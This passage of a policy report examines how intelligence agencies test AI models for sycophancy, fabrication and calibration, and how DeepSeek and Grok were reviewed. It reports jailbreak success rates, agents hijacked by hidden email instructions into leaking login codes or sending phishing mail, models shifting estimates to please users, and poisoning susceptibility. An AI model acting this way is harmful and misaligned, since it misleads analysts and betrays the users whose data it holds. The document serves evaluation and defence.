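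One set of reports isn't enough, because language models can give different answers to the same question by chance. The evaluators repeat the test on 200 questions and record a reversal whenever the estimate crosses 50 per cent. As a control, they ask each neutral question twice, and the answer reverses on eight questions, or 4 per cent. When the user disagrees with Lantern's original answer, the answer reverses on 36, or 18 per cent. The difference of 14 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of how often the user's opinion reverses the answer.

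Evaluators need to measure both how far a probability shifts and whether the answer reverses. A fall from 79 to 57 per cent is large, but the event remains "likely" and the answer does not reverse, while a fall from 51 to 49 per cent counts as a reversal but would hardly matter. Evaluators could also record how often the approved wording changes, since most readers will see that wording.

#### When a shift may be reasonable

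An analyst's opinion can be evidence. If she has studied the navy for 20 years, a sensible colleague might reconsider his estimate after hearing that she expects a bluff. The evaluators can make the opinion weaker evidence by telling Lantern that the user has read only the same 12 reports. They can also attribute the opinion to someone else, to distinguish sycophancy from a more general deference to people, which the BENGAL project CEDAR found.

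A model could also do well on the test by ignoring everything the user tells it. To catch this, the evaluators should include cases in which the user adds a new fact, for example that the fleet has returned its ammunition to storage. Lantern's estimate should fall in response to that fact but stay the same when the user merely repeats an opinion.

Tests of this kind would address a concern that Dover raises in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Intelligence*. He argues that agencies need to see how a model weighs evidence and how its responses change with different prompts. The sycophancy test shows how the responses change, even for a closed commercial product.

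### Scoring the estimates against events

A consistent model can still be consistently wrong. The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability estimates once the outcomes are known:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

In this formula, *p* is the estimated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

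If the fleet in the example attacks, Lantern's neutral estimate of 60 per cent scores (0.60 − 1)², or 0.16, while the flattering estimate of 35 per cent scores about 0.42. If the fleet stays in port, the neutral estimate scores 0.36 and the flattering one about 0.12. A flattering estimate can therefore score better in a single case because the user happened to be right.

If Lantern's neutral estimate is 60 per cent on each of 100 questions, and 60 of the events happen, its average score is 0.24. If users doubt every event and Lantern lowers each estimate to 35 per cent, the average worsens to about 0.30. The increase is 0.0625, the square of the 25-point shift (0.25).

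If the users had relevant knowledge and only 35 of the events happened, Lantern's lower estimates would score about 0.23, against 0.29 for the neutral ones, so agreeing with the users would have improved its accuracy. But an analyst who wanted a second opinion would still have received her own, and might mistake it for independent support.

#### Checking for overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if the events it rates 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. ICD 203's table makes this fairly easy to check. If Lantern rates 100 events "very likely", 80 to 95 of them should happen. If only 70 do, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and Lantern is overconfident.

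The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well a model separates likely events from unlikely ones. If 30 per cent of the events in a test happen, a model that answers "30 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but almost useless. Evaluators should therefore report how often the events in each probability band happened as well as the overall score.

Suitable questions are hard to find because Lantern may have learned the outcome of a past crisis from its training data, which would make it look better at forecasting than it is. Evaluators can use events that happened after the training data ends, or ask about the future and wait, though the supplier may have replaced the model before the results arrive. They can also use fictional crises to test for sycophancy, but not calibration, because fictional crises have no real outcome.

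### What researchers have found

John Borek, who teaches intelligence analysis at the University of New Hampshire, and Seth Marcotte, a graduate of his program, have published a test based on these standards. With support from ODNI, they graded the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's rating scale for tradecraft and compared it with the work of human analysts, according to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026).

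The models did poorly at describing the quality and credibility of sources, expressing uncertainty, and distinguishing facts from assumptions and judgments. They did best on analysis of alternatives, relevance and implications, and clear and logical argument. The university's summary omits the scores, the number of drafts and the model versions, so it doesn't show how large the differences were or whether the models did worse than the people.

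Still, the pattern is worrying, because a draft that argues well but handles its sources badly may persuade a reader who has no time to check them. The high ratings for alternatives are also less reassuring than they look. A model can list several plausible explanations for a naval build-up and overlook the only report that supports one of them. Newer models may do better on the weak points. The summary does not mention any test in which the researchers changed the user's opinion, and a rating scale for finished products wouldn't require one.

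*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests models on a related task, writing reports about hackers. In part of the test, a model must extract technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, from an article and match the hackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of methods. Evaluators can check these answers against a key, and they judge the rest of the report by criteria that human experts use.

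The benchmark's designers want summaries that are "significantly richer and more actionable" than the original articles, a sensible goal for an analyst's assistant. But a summary can be richer than its source only if the model adds material. Evaluators who reward these additions also need to check where they came from, or they may encourage fabrication.

Research on open-source intelligence more generally has the same weakness. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a survey published in July 2026, concludes that demonstrations of what AI can do have "substantially outpaced" evaluation. It finds that the field largely lacks standard benchmarks, methods for checking hallucinations, and evaluation by human analysts. An agency therefore can't learn from published work on similar systems how often Lantern will mislead its staff.

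### Can human review catch the errors?

The usual reply is that Lantern writes only a draft, which an analyst checks and a supervisor reviews, and that the agency remains responsible for what it publishes. ICD 203 already works this way for people, since a junior analyst can also misread a report or become attached to a theory. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, says it is feasible to trust generative AI with routine updates and summaries if people check its work, but warns that those summaries "can also be full of lies".

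Human review should work best for catching fabrication, provided someone opens the sources. If each summary has 12 citations and an analyst needs three minutes to check each one, reviewing a summary takes 36 minutes. Checking 2,000 summaries a month would take 1,200 hours, or roughly the working time of eight people. An agency might save little by using the model, and busy analysts would be tempted to check only the citations that looked suspicious.

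Checking the citations is not enough to find omissions. The analyst would have to read the reports that Lantern left out, and reading all of them would make the summary unnecessary. A supervisor who knows the subject may notice that something is missing, but only if he has seen the report elsewhere.

Sycophancy is even harder to detect, because the analyst reviewing the answer is often the person whose opinion influenced it. A second reviewer who disagrees with her is more likely to notice the slant, although he won't know that Lantern would have written something different for him.

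In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI-generated assessments because these sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when short of time. She also fears that junior analysts will learn less if they consult a model instead of a mentor, which would eventually leave agencies with weaker reviewers.

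Her article makes an argument and reports no experiment. In one of the weaker parts, she supports her claim that AI cannot think with language models' replies when asked whether they can reason, but a model's description of itself is poor evidence either way. Her warning about uncritical acceptance doesn't depend on that claim. The concern is older than language models, and she cites a 2010 review of complacency and bias in people's use of automation.

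Pfaff recommends that analysts identify AI contributions and describe their prompts, and that agencies keep audit logs and investigate whether AI contributed when an assessment turns out to be wrong. Disclosing the prompts would be especially useful because reviewers could see what they revealed about the analyst's opinion. She also suggests using several models to avoid converging on the same conclusion. That could help with random errors, but models that are all biased toward the user's opinion would still converge on it.

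#### How to test the reviewers

An agency can test whether analysts catch errors in review by planting some. Evaluators might give 60 analysts ten drafts each, half of them containing a single planted fault. Each fault would be an invented citation, an omitted report, or an argument tilted towards an opinion the analyst had expressed earlier. The evaluators would then count how many faults of each kind the analysts found and how many sound passages they wrongly rejected.

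A single overall figure for "human review" would be misleading, because analysts may catch some kinds of error more often than others. Hypothetically, if they caught 80 per cent of the invented citations but only 20 per cent of the tilted arguments, ten summaries a month with invented citations would become two, while eight in ten of the tilted arguments would get through.

Adding a supervisor would help less than simple arithmetic suggests. Two reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of errors would together miss 4 per cent if their mistakes were independent. But the supervisor reads the same convincing text as the analyst, and he may check it less carefully because he assumes the analyst has already done so.

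Evaluators can also measure how much Lantern influences an analyst's own judgment. They ask her for an estimate, show her Lantern's, and then ask again:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (Lantern's estimate − first estimate)

If she starts at 40 per cent, sees Lantern's estimate of 80 and finishes at 60, the weight is 0.5. The weight alone does not show whether she was right to move. Evaluators would want a high weight when Lantern's reasoning is sound and a weight near zero when it rests on a planted error.

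According to the July 2026 survey, published research on AI for open-source intelligence includes very little evaluation by human analysts, so there is little direct evidence in this field that review is sufficient or that it fails. Because types of error differ, an agency still has good reason to test the model itself for fabrication, omission and sycophancy, even if it trusts its staff. Asking analysts to write down their own judgment before they consult Lantern would also take little effort, and it would keep their questions from revealing their opinion to the model.

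### What is public about agencies' own tests

ODNI's support for Borek and Marcotte shows that it is interested in grading models against its standards, but their study is academic research, not a decision to approve a model. No intelligence agency is publicly known to have required a model to pass a test based on ICD 203, or to have released results from a sycophancy test like the one above.

The intelligence staff of an Air Force wing have asked researchers how to verify that a language model complies with ICD 203. Their request, *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, is an undated entry in an Air University list. They note that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that a model may invent its sources. A human analyst who behaved this way, they write, "would not be trusted at best". A related entry, *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*,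 also asks how to connect a model to new Air Force data without increasing hallucinations. The staff seeking help evidently did not have a satisfactory method, although another part of the government might have had one.

The intelligence community's 2024 strategy for open-source intelligence called for open-source specialists to take a leading role in testing generative AI and developing methods for its use, and it named hallucinations as a risk, according to The Washington Times (2024). It is not publicly known what those specialists have tested or what they found.

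Under ICD 203, every agency must run a program to evaluate its analytic products, and ODNI reviews products across the community, choosing particular areas each year and reporting its findings to Congress. ODNI could use these existing powers to review products written with AI and compare their ratings with those of other products. The comparison would have to account for the difficulty of the subjects, since analysts may use AI mostly for easier ones. Agencies are also allowed to add their own standards, so one could require a sycophancy test without waiting for a new directive.

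ODNI could publish the design of such a test while keeping the intelligence reports and the models' scores secret. NSA's *Strategic Partnerships and AI-Based Technologies to Improve Trust in Multimedia* (2025) describes how SemaFor, a Pentagon research program on faked media, evaluated its tools on 34 tasks for detecting fakes, 29 for finding out where they came from and 13 for determining why someone made them. A similar outline for language models could list the faults that agencies test for and the measures they use.

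## How the imagery agency and the CIA approve models for their analysts

Under ICD 505, each agency approves its own models, and two agencies have made parts of their practice public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones, accredits software that finds objects in them. The CIA plans to build generative tools into the systems its analysts use, and its deputy director has described what the tools will do. NGA's software is easier to test than the CIA's tools because an expert can count the aircraft in a picture, but nobody can check a forecast on the day an analyst writes it.

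### NGA's accreditation scheme

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, announced the scheme on 30 August 2024. It is called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM (pronounced "A-GAME"). GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, is what analysts learn about places and activities on Earth from imagery and mapping data.

In a press release a few days later, NGA (2024) described accreditation as an evaluation of how a program develops and tests its models. A reviewer of a ship detector might ask whether the developer kept its test pictures separate from its training pictures. If both sets included the same harbour, photographed minutes apart, a high score might only show that the model had memorised the harbour. Conclusions about a developer's procedures can remain valid after it releases a new version of the model. But a careful developer can still produce a poor model, so the agency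 needs the model's test results too.

The press release doesn't specify what a developer must submit, who judges it or what score is enough. NGA made the scheme one of Mark Munsell's responsibilities when it appointed him chief AI officer, so the agency that wants to use the models also runs their accreditation.

Whitworth worried that the government might act on a mistaken identification and the country might have to apologise, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). He wanted the rest of the Defense Department to adopt the same standards eventually. The pilot was to cover some generative AI, but he said it was mostly about models that interpret pictures.

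By May 2026, NGA was inviting companies to join a 90-day accreditation campaign for computer vision models, which SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reported would run until 21 July. The agency's deputy director, Brett Markham, said it had neither the time nor the expertise to build frontier models from scratch. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that companies with accredited models could gain an advantage in bidding for contracts, because the government would consider those models vetted for operational use.

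That advantage should attract more developers, but it also gives them a reason to tune their models to the test. NGA could limit this by keeping its test pictures secret and replacing them regularly, much as NIST did with its hidden models in the TrojAI contests. The campaign would not cover a language model such as Lantern.

### Scoring a detector against labelled pictures

Imagery suits a scheme like this because people can prepare the correct answers in advance. Experts draw a box around every aircraft in a set of pictures, the model marks what it finds, and a program compares the two. Whitworth said in The Cipher Brief's interview *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that "there are some metrics" for the agency's AI. The usual metrics for this kind of task are precision, the share of the model's marks that are correct, and recall, the share of the real objects that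 it finds. NGA's press release on the scheme mentions neither.

Engineers can raise one figure at the expense of the other by changing how confident the model must be before it marks something. If the pictures contain 200 aircraft, the results might be:

| Confidence required | Marks | Correct marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 250 | 190 | 76% | 95% |
| Medium | 180 | 162 | 90% | 81% |
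| High | 120 | 118 | 98% | 59% |

The best setting depends on the use. Whitworth told reporters that NGA looks for new obstacles near airfields and newly discovered underwater mountains. Missing one of these could kill people, so high recall is worth some false alarms. In air strike targeting, a false alarm could be the fatal mistake. A single pass mark for both uses would be too lax for one or too strict for the other.

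Evaluators also need a rule for when a mark is close enough to count. A common one takes the area where the model's box and the expert's box overlap and divides it by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 10 metres square and the model's is 2 metres too far to the left, the overlap is 80 square metres and the total is 120, which gives 0.67. Many tests accept anything above 0.5.

#### How a good score can mislead

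An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 180 of the 200 aircraft are transport planes and 20 are bombers. A model that finds 171 of the transport planes but only six of the bombers has an overall recall of 88.5 per cent, although it misses 70 per cent of the bombers, which matter most. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each type of object. They should also do so for different sensors, seasons and landscapes, because a model that learned to find tanks in the desert may do badly in snow.

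Precision also depends on how common the object is, just as a backdoor detector's alarms become less reliable when few models are compromised. A model might have a precision of 99 per cent on a test in which half the pictures show a missile launcher. Over open country, where perhaps one picture in 2,000 shows one, its precision could drop to about 5 per cent.

Labelling enough pictures is expensive. NGA planned a $700 million competition for companies to label data, according to Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024), which also reported the accreditation pilot. The agency's own analysts also produce labels as they work. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* that computer vision runs on an image first and helps him decide which images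 to look at. Analysts add their observations, which go back into the AI systems.

These observations are useful for training, but they could make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 pictures show a submarine and the software flags 80 of them. If analysts look only at flagged pictures, they will record only the 80 that the software found, and its recall will seem to be 100 per cent when it is really 80. To get the right figure, NGA would need people to examine a random sample of the pictures the software did not flag. It is not publicly known whether the agency does this.

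Even experts can mislabel images. If an enemy parks an inflatable decoy on a runway and the labeller mistakes it for a fighter, a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct. If ground photographs or later intelligence reveal the decoy, evaluators can correct the label and rescore the model.

### Why a drafted judgment has no answer key

Suppose a satellite picture shows 12 fuel trucks beside a naval base. Evaluators can check the number of trucks. Lantern then uses this count and some written reports to draft the sentence "The fleet is likely to sail within a month." Evaluators can't check that sentence when Lantern writes it, because the outcome hasn't happened yet and the admiral may not even have decided whether to sail.

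Evaluators can wait and score many such forecasts against events, but the outcomes don't always show whether a forecast was sound. A policymaker who reads the warning may threaten the other government, which then keeps its fleet in port. The forecast would count as a miss even if the fleet would have sailed without the threat. Many judgments are about motives, such as whether a government is bluffing, and outsiders may never find out.

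Competent analysts may write different assessments from the same reports, so one expert's draft isn't the only right answer. If evaluators graded Lantern by its similarity to that draft, they would mark it down for including something the analyst had missed.

The same difficulty could arise at NGA as its models take on more interpretation. SpaceNews describes growing interest in models that combine imagery with text reports and signals data, and notes that algorithms are worse than human analysts at interpreting context. Evaluators can check a model's count of 12 trucks against the image. If the model also reports that a unit is preparing to move, they cannot verify that from the image alone, and an accreditation based on counting trucks would not cover it.

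NGA also introduced a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products in 2025, according to Edwards (2026, *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*). A disclosure can prompt readers to check a product more carefully, but it doesn't make the product more accurate.

### The CIA's AI "coworkers"

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described the agency's plans for AI in a speech on 9 April 2026. According to Cointelegraph's *CIA to integrate AI 'co-workers' to process intelligence, catch spies*, he said the CIA would have AI "coworkers" in all of its analytic platforms within a couple of years, and called them "a kind of classified version of generative AI". They would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and would flag trends for people to examine. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) and a longer version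 in Government Executive give the fullest accounts of his tradecraft remarks. The Defense One article includes no test results from Ellis.

Ellis said the tools would not "do the thinking" for analysts. That is hard to reconcile with having them draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an assessment and often the only part a busy reader remembers. An analyst who starts from Lantern's conclusion may reason differently from one who starts with a blank page, even if she has the final say. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff's article in the CIA's own journal, warns that such tools may push analysts towards the most common interpretation and discourage dissent. If every platform had the same AI coworker, the CIA could test for this by giving the same reports to two groups of analysts, one with the tool and one without, and comparing the range of conclusions.

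#### A report written by AI

Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relies on Politico, describes the report as "fully autonomous" and says that the agency tested the 300 projects. Defense One uses neither description. The differences matter because a project may never become an approved tool, and a report that AI drafted for an editor is much less risky than one that nobody checked.

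They also affect whether the 2024 framework, which was still in force when Ellis spoke, presumed the use to be high-impact. That presumption covered finished analysis that AI produced alone, so it would not have applied if an analyst edited the draft or if the "report" was raw information. Defense One's account doesn't include the report's subject, its accuracy or how it was checked before release.

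#### Suppliers and the approval of tools

Ellis did not name the companies whose models the CIA's analysts use. He said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI and was looking to use several vendors. Anthropic had earlier refused to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, though Ellis did not name the company.

Using several suppliers protects the agency if one withdraws, but it also requires more testing. If the CIA offers three models and each supplier releases four versions a year, evaluators have 12 versions to assess each year. They also have to watch for differences between the models, because an analyst whose first model disagrees with her could try the other two until one supports her view. That would have much the same effect as using a single sycophantic model.

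#### Testing the tool that checks drafts

Comparing drafts with tradecraft standards is the most promising part of the plan for analytic integrity. It is easier to test than drafting, because evaluators can measure the tool's precision and recall in finding faults. Suppose experienced reviewers find 80 faults in 100 old drafts. The tool flags 90 passages, and 60 of them contain faults that the reviewers found. Its precision is about 67 per cent (60 of 90) and its recall is 75 per cent (60 of 80).

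The reviewers' list of faults is less dependable than a count of aircraft because experts may disagree about whether a caveat is adequate. If two groups graded the same drafts separately, evaluators could see how much of the tool's apparent error is ordinary disagreement between experts. Evaluators should also count each kind of fault separately, because a tool could catch every missing probability term and still overlook a report the draft left out, especially if it is given the draft without the underlying reports.

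If Lantern both writes a draft and checks it against the original report, it might misread the report the same way both times and miss the error. A different model, or a person with access to the report, would be more likely to catch it. Ellis's reported remarks don't cover whether the CIA would separate drafting from checking, or whether it would hold back a draft that failed the check.

The need for dependable checks will grow if the CIA carries out its longer-term plan. Ellis expects that within a decade the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers will manage teams of AI agents.

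### What inspectors general have found

Inspectors general are independent watchdogs within government agencies. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2023 required each inspector general who oversees part of the intelligence community, including the CIA's, to audit efforts to develop, buy, adopt and maintain AI that improves intelligence collection.

On 9 December 2024, NGA's inspector general completed an audit of whether the agency was following ODNI's policies and the relevant law, and of what was slowing its adoption of AI. According to NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), the agency was following ODNI's ethical principles but lacked a complete inventory of its AI for collection and analysis. It had also sent ODNI incomplete data about its AI work.

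The missing inventory matters because an agency can't confirm that it has tested all its models if it doesn't know which ones it has. By March 2025 the auditors were satisfied that NGA had dealt with the problem, and later that year they closed their recommendation on the data for ODNI, according to NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The published summaries of the audit contain no error rates for any model.

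Some of the delay came from ODNI. NGA had fully carried out two of the five provisions that applied to it, but could not carry out the other three until the Director of National Intelligence acted. The Treasury Department's inspector general found a similar problem at that department's small intelligence office, which had implemented three of its seven provisions, two of them late. The office was waiting for guidelines from the Director of National Intelligence on three of the remaining four (Treasury OIG, 2025).

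#### Maven

Maven is a military program that uses computer vision to detect and track objects in images and video. The Pentagon started it in 2017, and NGA took over the imagery side in December 2022. In February 2026, the Pentagon's and NGA's inspectors general published a joint evaluation of how well NGA had brought Maven into its work. They found significant progress. According to the unclassified summary in NGA OIG's next *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), they also found, outside the evaluation's stated scope, that NGA had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's current and future AI capabilities.

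They recommended a documented process with milestones, a plan for maintaining the capabilities and a way for users to submit requests. Accreditation can't replace this process. It may show that a ship detector is good enough, but someone still has to decide whether analysts need it more than a better tank detector, and who will retest it when ships or cameras change.

#### Software outside the approval process

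In their annual evaluations, evaluators rated NGA's information security program "not effective" for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. In 2025 the evaluators told NGA to enforce its criteria for systems with a continuous authorization to operate, an approval that depends on constant monitoring rather than a fixed expiry date. Without that monitoring, a model with this approval could fall out of compliance unnoticed.

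In September 2025, the inspector general also warned of unauthorized software on NGA's networks. The agency investigated how it got there, but by the end of March 2026 it had not completed the recommendation to remove the programs or put them through security assessment and approval. The public summaries don't identify the software, so it is unclear whether any of it was AI. Staff who can install unapproved software can also bypass the approval process for models.

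#### Findings that remain secret

The Pentagon's inspector general began a follow-up on 29 June 2026 to find out which earlier recommendations on AI and quantum technology remained open. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists the Maven evaluation and an August 2023 evaluation of how the defense intelligence agencies use human language technology. That term usually covers software that transcribes, translates or searches speech and text, so the 2023 evaluation is probably the most relevant of these reviews to the work analysts now want language models to do. Both full reports are classified, so any error rates in them are not public.

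## DeepSeek and Grok: what happened after adverse findings

Two commercial language models, DeepSeek and Grok, have drawn enough official criticism for outsiders to compare it with the decisions that followed. DeepSeek is a family of open-weight models from a Chinese company of the same name, which also offers them through an app. Grok comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In December 2025, Congress ordered DeepSeek's app removed from intelligence systems. Two months later, the Pentagon agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems, although two federal agencies had reportedly raised concerns about the model.

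### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to evaluate frontier models from China. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies.

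CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's online service, as Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, explains. The results therefore describe the models, and they can't show what the app does with its users' data. The table combines figures from NIST's summary and Ticong's article:

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | US models |
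|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tests in which an agent tried to send out login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Misleading Chinese government narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Misleading Chinese government narratives, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Hacking problems solved on the Cybench test | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |

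A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety rules. DeepSeek's weakness to jailbreaks would worry a company that serves the public, but it matters less to an intelligence agency, whose cyber operators may want help with hacking anyway. The agency still couldn't rely on the model's own rules to stop an employee from misusing it.

#### Hijacked agents

Hijacking is a more direct threat to an agency. An attacker hides an instruction, such as one to forward the user's passwords, in an email or other material that an AI agent will read. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test in which the agent works in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI inserts attacks into this material and records whether the agent carries out any part of the attacker's task.

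In the 2025 evaluation's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions.

A ratio like this can mislead, because 12 times a tiny risk may still be small. The figures for login codes are more informative. If an attacker planted five instructions, and each independently had a 37 per cent chance of working, at least one would work about 90 per cent of the time. At the US models' rate of 4 per cent, that would fall to about 18 per cent. The US models were much safer, but an agency would still have needed to guard them.

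#### Chinese government narratives

The test of political narratives came closest to measuring faulty analysis. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. In a later evaluation of another Chinese model, CAISI (2025) describes its measure as the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers align with. An answer that agrees with one of four talking points, for example, scores 25 per cent.

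Overall, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the US models, according to NIST's summary. Ticong's figures for V3.1 show a smaller gap in English, roughly double, and a wider one in Chinese. An agency that tested a model only in English could therefore underestimate the problem for analysts who work with Chinese documents. If an analyst asked for a summary of Chinese press reports about a disputed reef, for example, the model might present Beijing's claim as settled fact.

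This fault differs from sycophancy because the slant comes from the model and would be there whichever side the analyst favoured. A test that varied only her opinion might therefore miss it. The fault also differs from fabrication, because the claim may have a real source that the model should have treated with more caution. None of the findings in NIST's summary concerns sycophancy or invented sources.

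In the evaluation, three models from one company did worse than four American ones on most of the tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", which is a broader claim than the results support. The researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review.

### The order to remove DeepSeek

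Congress passed the removal order as section 6604 of Public Law 119-60, enacted on 18 December 2025. According to PolicyRisk's text, the Director of National Intelligence must write standards that require agencies to remove "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from their national security systems. The order also covers systems that contractors run for the agencies. ODNI had 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to write the first version.

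The standards must include exceptions for "national security purposes and research activities", along with rules for reducing the risk when an agency uses an exception. The research exception would let an agency study DeepSeek to learn what the Chinese military could do with it. The national security exception could be very broad, since almost everything an intelligence agency does has a national security purpose. How strict the ban is in practice depends on ODNI's standards, which the section doesn't require ODNI to publish.

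Whether the order covers the weights is also debatable. An agency could run them on its own server behind its own interface, much as CAISI did. A cautious lawyer would probably treat this as a DeepSeek service, but a literal reader could argue that the agency had installed neither the application nor its successor. A local copy with no outside connection wouldn't send anything to China, but it would still repeat the narratives because, as Ticong notes, the censorship appears to be part of the model rather than an external filter.

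### Was the ban about test results or the supplier?

The wording of the law suggests that Congress based the ban on who supplies the model. Section 6604 doesn't mention CAISI's results or set a passing score, and DeepSeek can't get the ban lifted by passing a test. The ban also covers successors, so it applies to versions that nobody had tested or built.

The political case against DeepSeek also predated CAISI's published figures by more than five months. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security" in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). The committee argued that the app sent data to China, created security vulnerabilities and relied on a model that censored and manipulated information as Chinese law required. It also said DeepSeek appeared to have built the model with stolen American technology. Better test results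 could address the complaints about vulnerabilities and censorship, but not those about theft or sending data to China.

Nationality alone doesn't explain the law either, because section 6604 applies to only one Chinese company. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which the section doesn't cover, aligned with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528 on the same expanded set of questions. Kimi's omission is weak evidence, though, because CAISI published its result only six days before the law took effect, and other purchasing rules may keep such models out.

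CAISI's figures may still have helped persuade some legislators, since they were public for 11 weeks before the bill became law. The text doesn't indicate how much weight anyone gave them. Most likely, Congress acted against a well-known supplier it already distrusted, and the tests gave it further reasons.

There is a good argument for judging a supplier this way. Tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor, as the TrojAI program showed, and a company under a rival government's authority may have to obey orders its customers never see. But a ban on one supplier doesn't protect an agency from the same faults in models it is allowed to use.

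Later tests show how much Chinese models can differ. In July 2026, CAISI reported that none of the 31 publicly available attacks it tried had hijacked GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's software also tailored attacks to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak, but never refused in a test that asked it to develop working exploits.

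CAISI (2026) tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In 2025, GPT-5-mini had done comparable work for 35 per cent less than the best DeepSeek model, but V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose for comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. The published results cover ability and cost but give no figures for hijacking or political narratives. In its July assessment, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, apparently including DeepSeek V4. The ban applies to V4 Pro whatever its test results.

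### The reviews of Grok

The evidence about Grok is much thinner, and most of it comes from one newspaper report. On 27 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal published "Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot", by Shalini Ramachandran, Heather Somerville and Amrith Ramkumar. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, quoted it at length in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

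According to the passages in Warren (2026), the NSA "conducted a classified review" and found that Grok raised security concerns that other models didn't. The passages don't specify the concerns, the version of Grok or the date of the review. The Journal also cited "people who have reviewed Grok in the government setting", who said recent testing showed it was more susceptible to data poisoning than other models.

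The finding about sycophancy came from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency. According to Futurism's account of the Journal's report, GSA viewed Grok as too sycophantic and too easily manipulated, and anonymous insiders said the concerns had reached GSA's head, Ed Forst. Public Citizen, which campaigns against federal use of Grok, also describes the Journal's report in its statement *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, but uses the phrase "overly compliant". It adds that GSA officials thought the model might not meet government ethics standards.

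An overly compliant model might write a phishing email on request, which is a different fault from agreeing with a user's opinion. A model can have both faults, but evaluators need different tests to find them. Neither account includes an error rate or describes how GSA tested Grok, so it is unclear whether anyone measured how a user's opinion affected its answers.

The warning about data poisoning is also hard to apply to a classified network unless the agency knows which kind of poisoning the testers tried. A copy of Grok with fixed weights on a closed network wouldn't retrieve false pages from the internet, but it could still be affected by poisoned training data or retrieve a false report from the agency's own files.

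The Journal reported that the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI circulated memos about Grok's safety and resigned partly because he thought safety and governance had become "an afterthought". The memos are further evidence that officials had raised concerns internally, but Warren's letter doesn't include their technical content.

#### GSA's two roles

In September 2025, GSA also announced an agreement with xAI to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per organisation (GSA, 2025). An earlier deal had apparently fallen through. According to FedScoop, two sources told Wired they believed GSA had dropped it because of views the chatbot had expressed.

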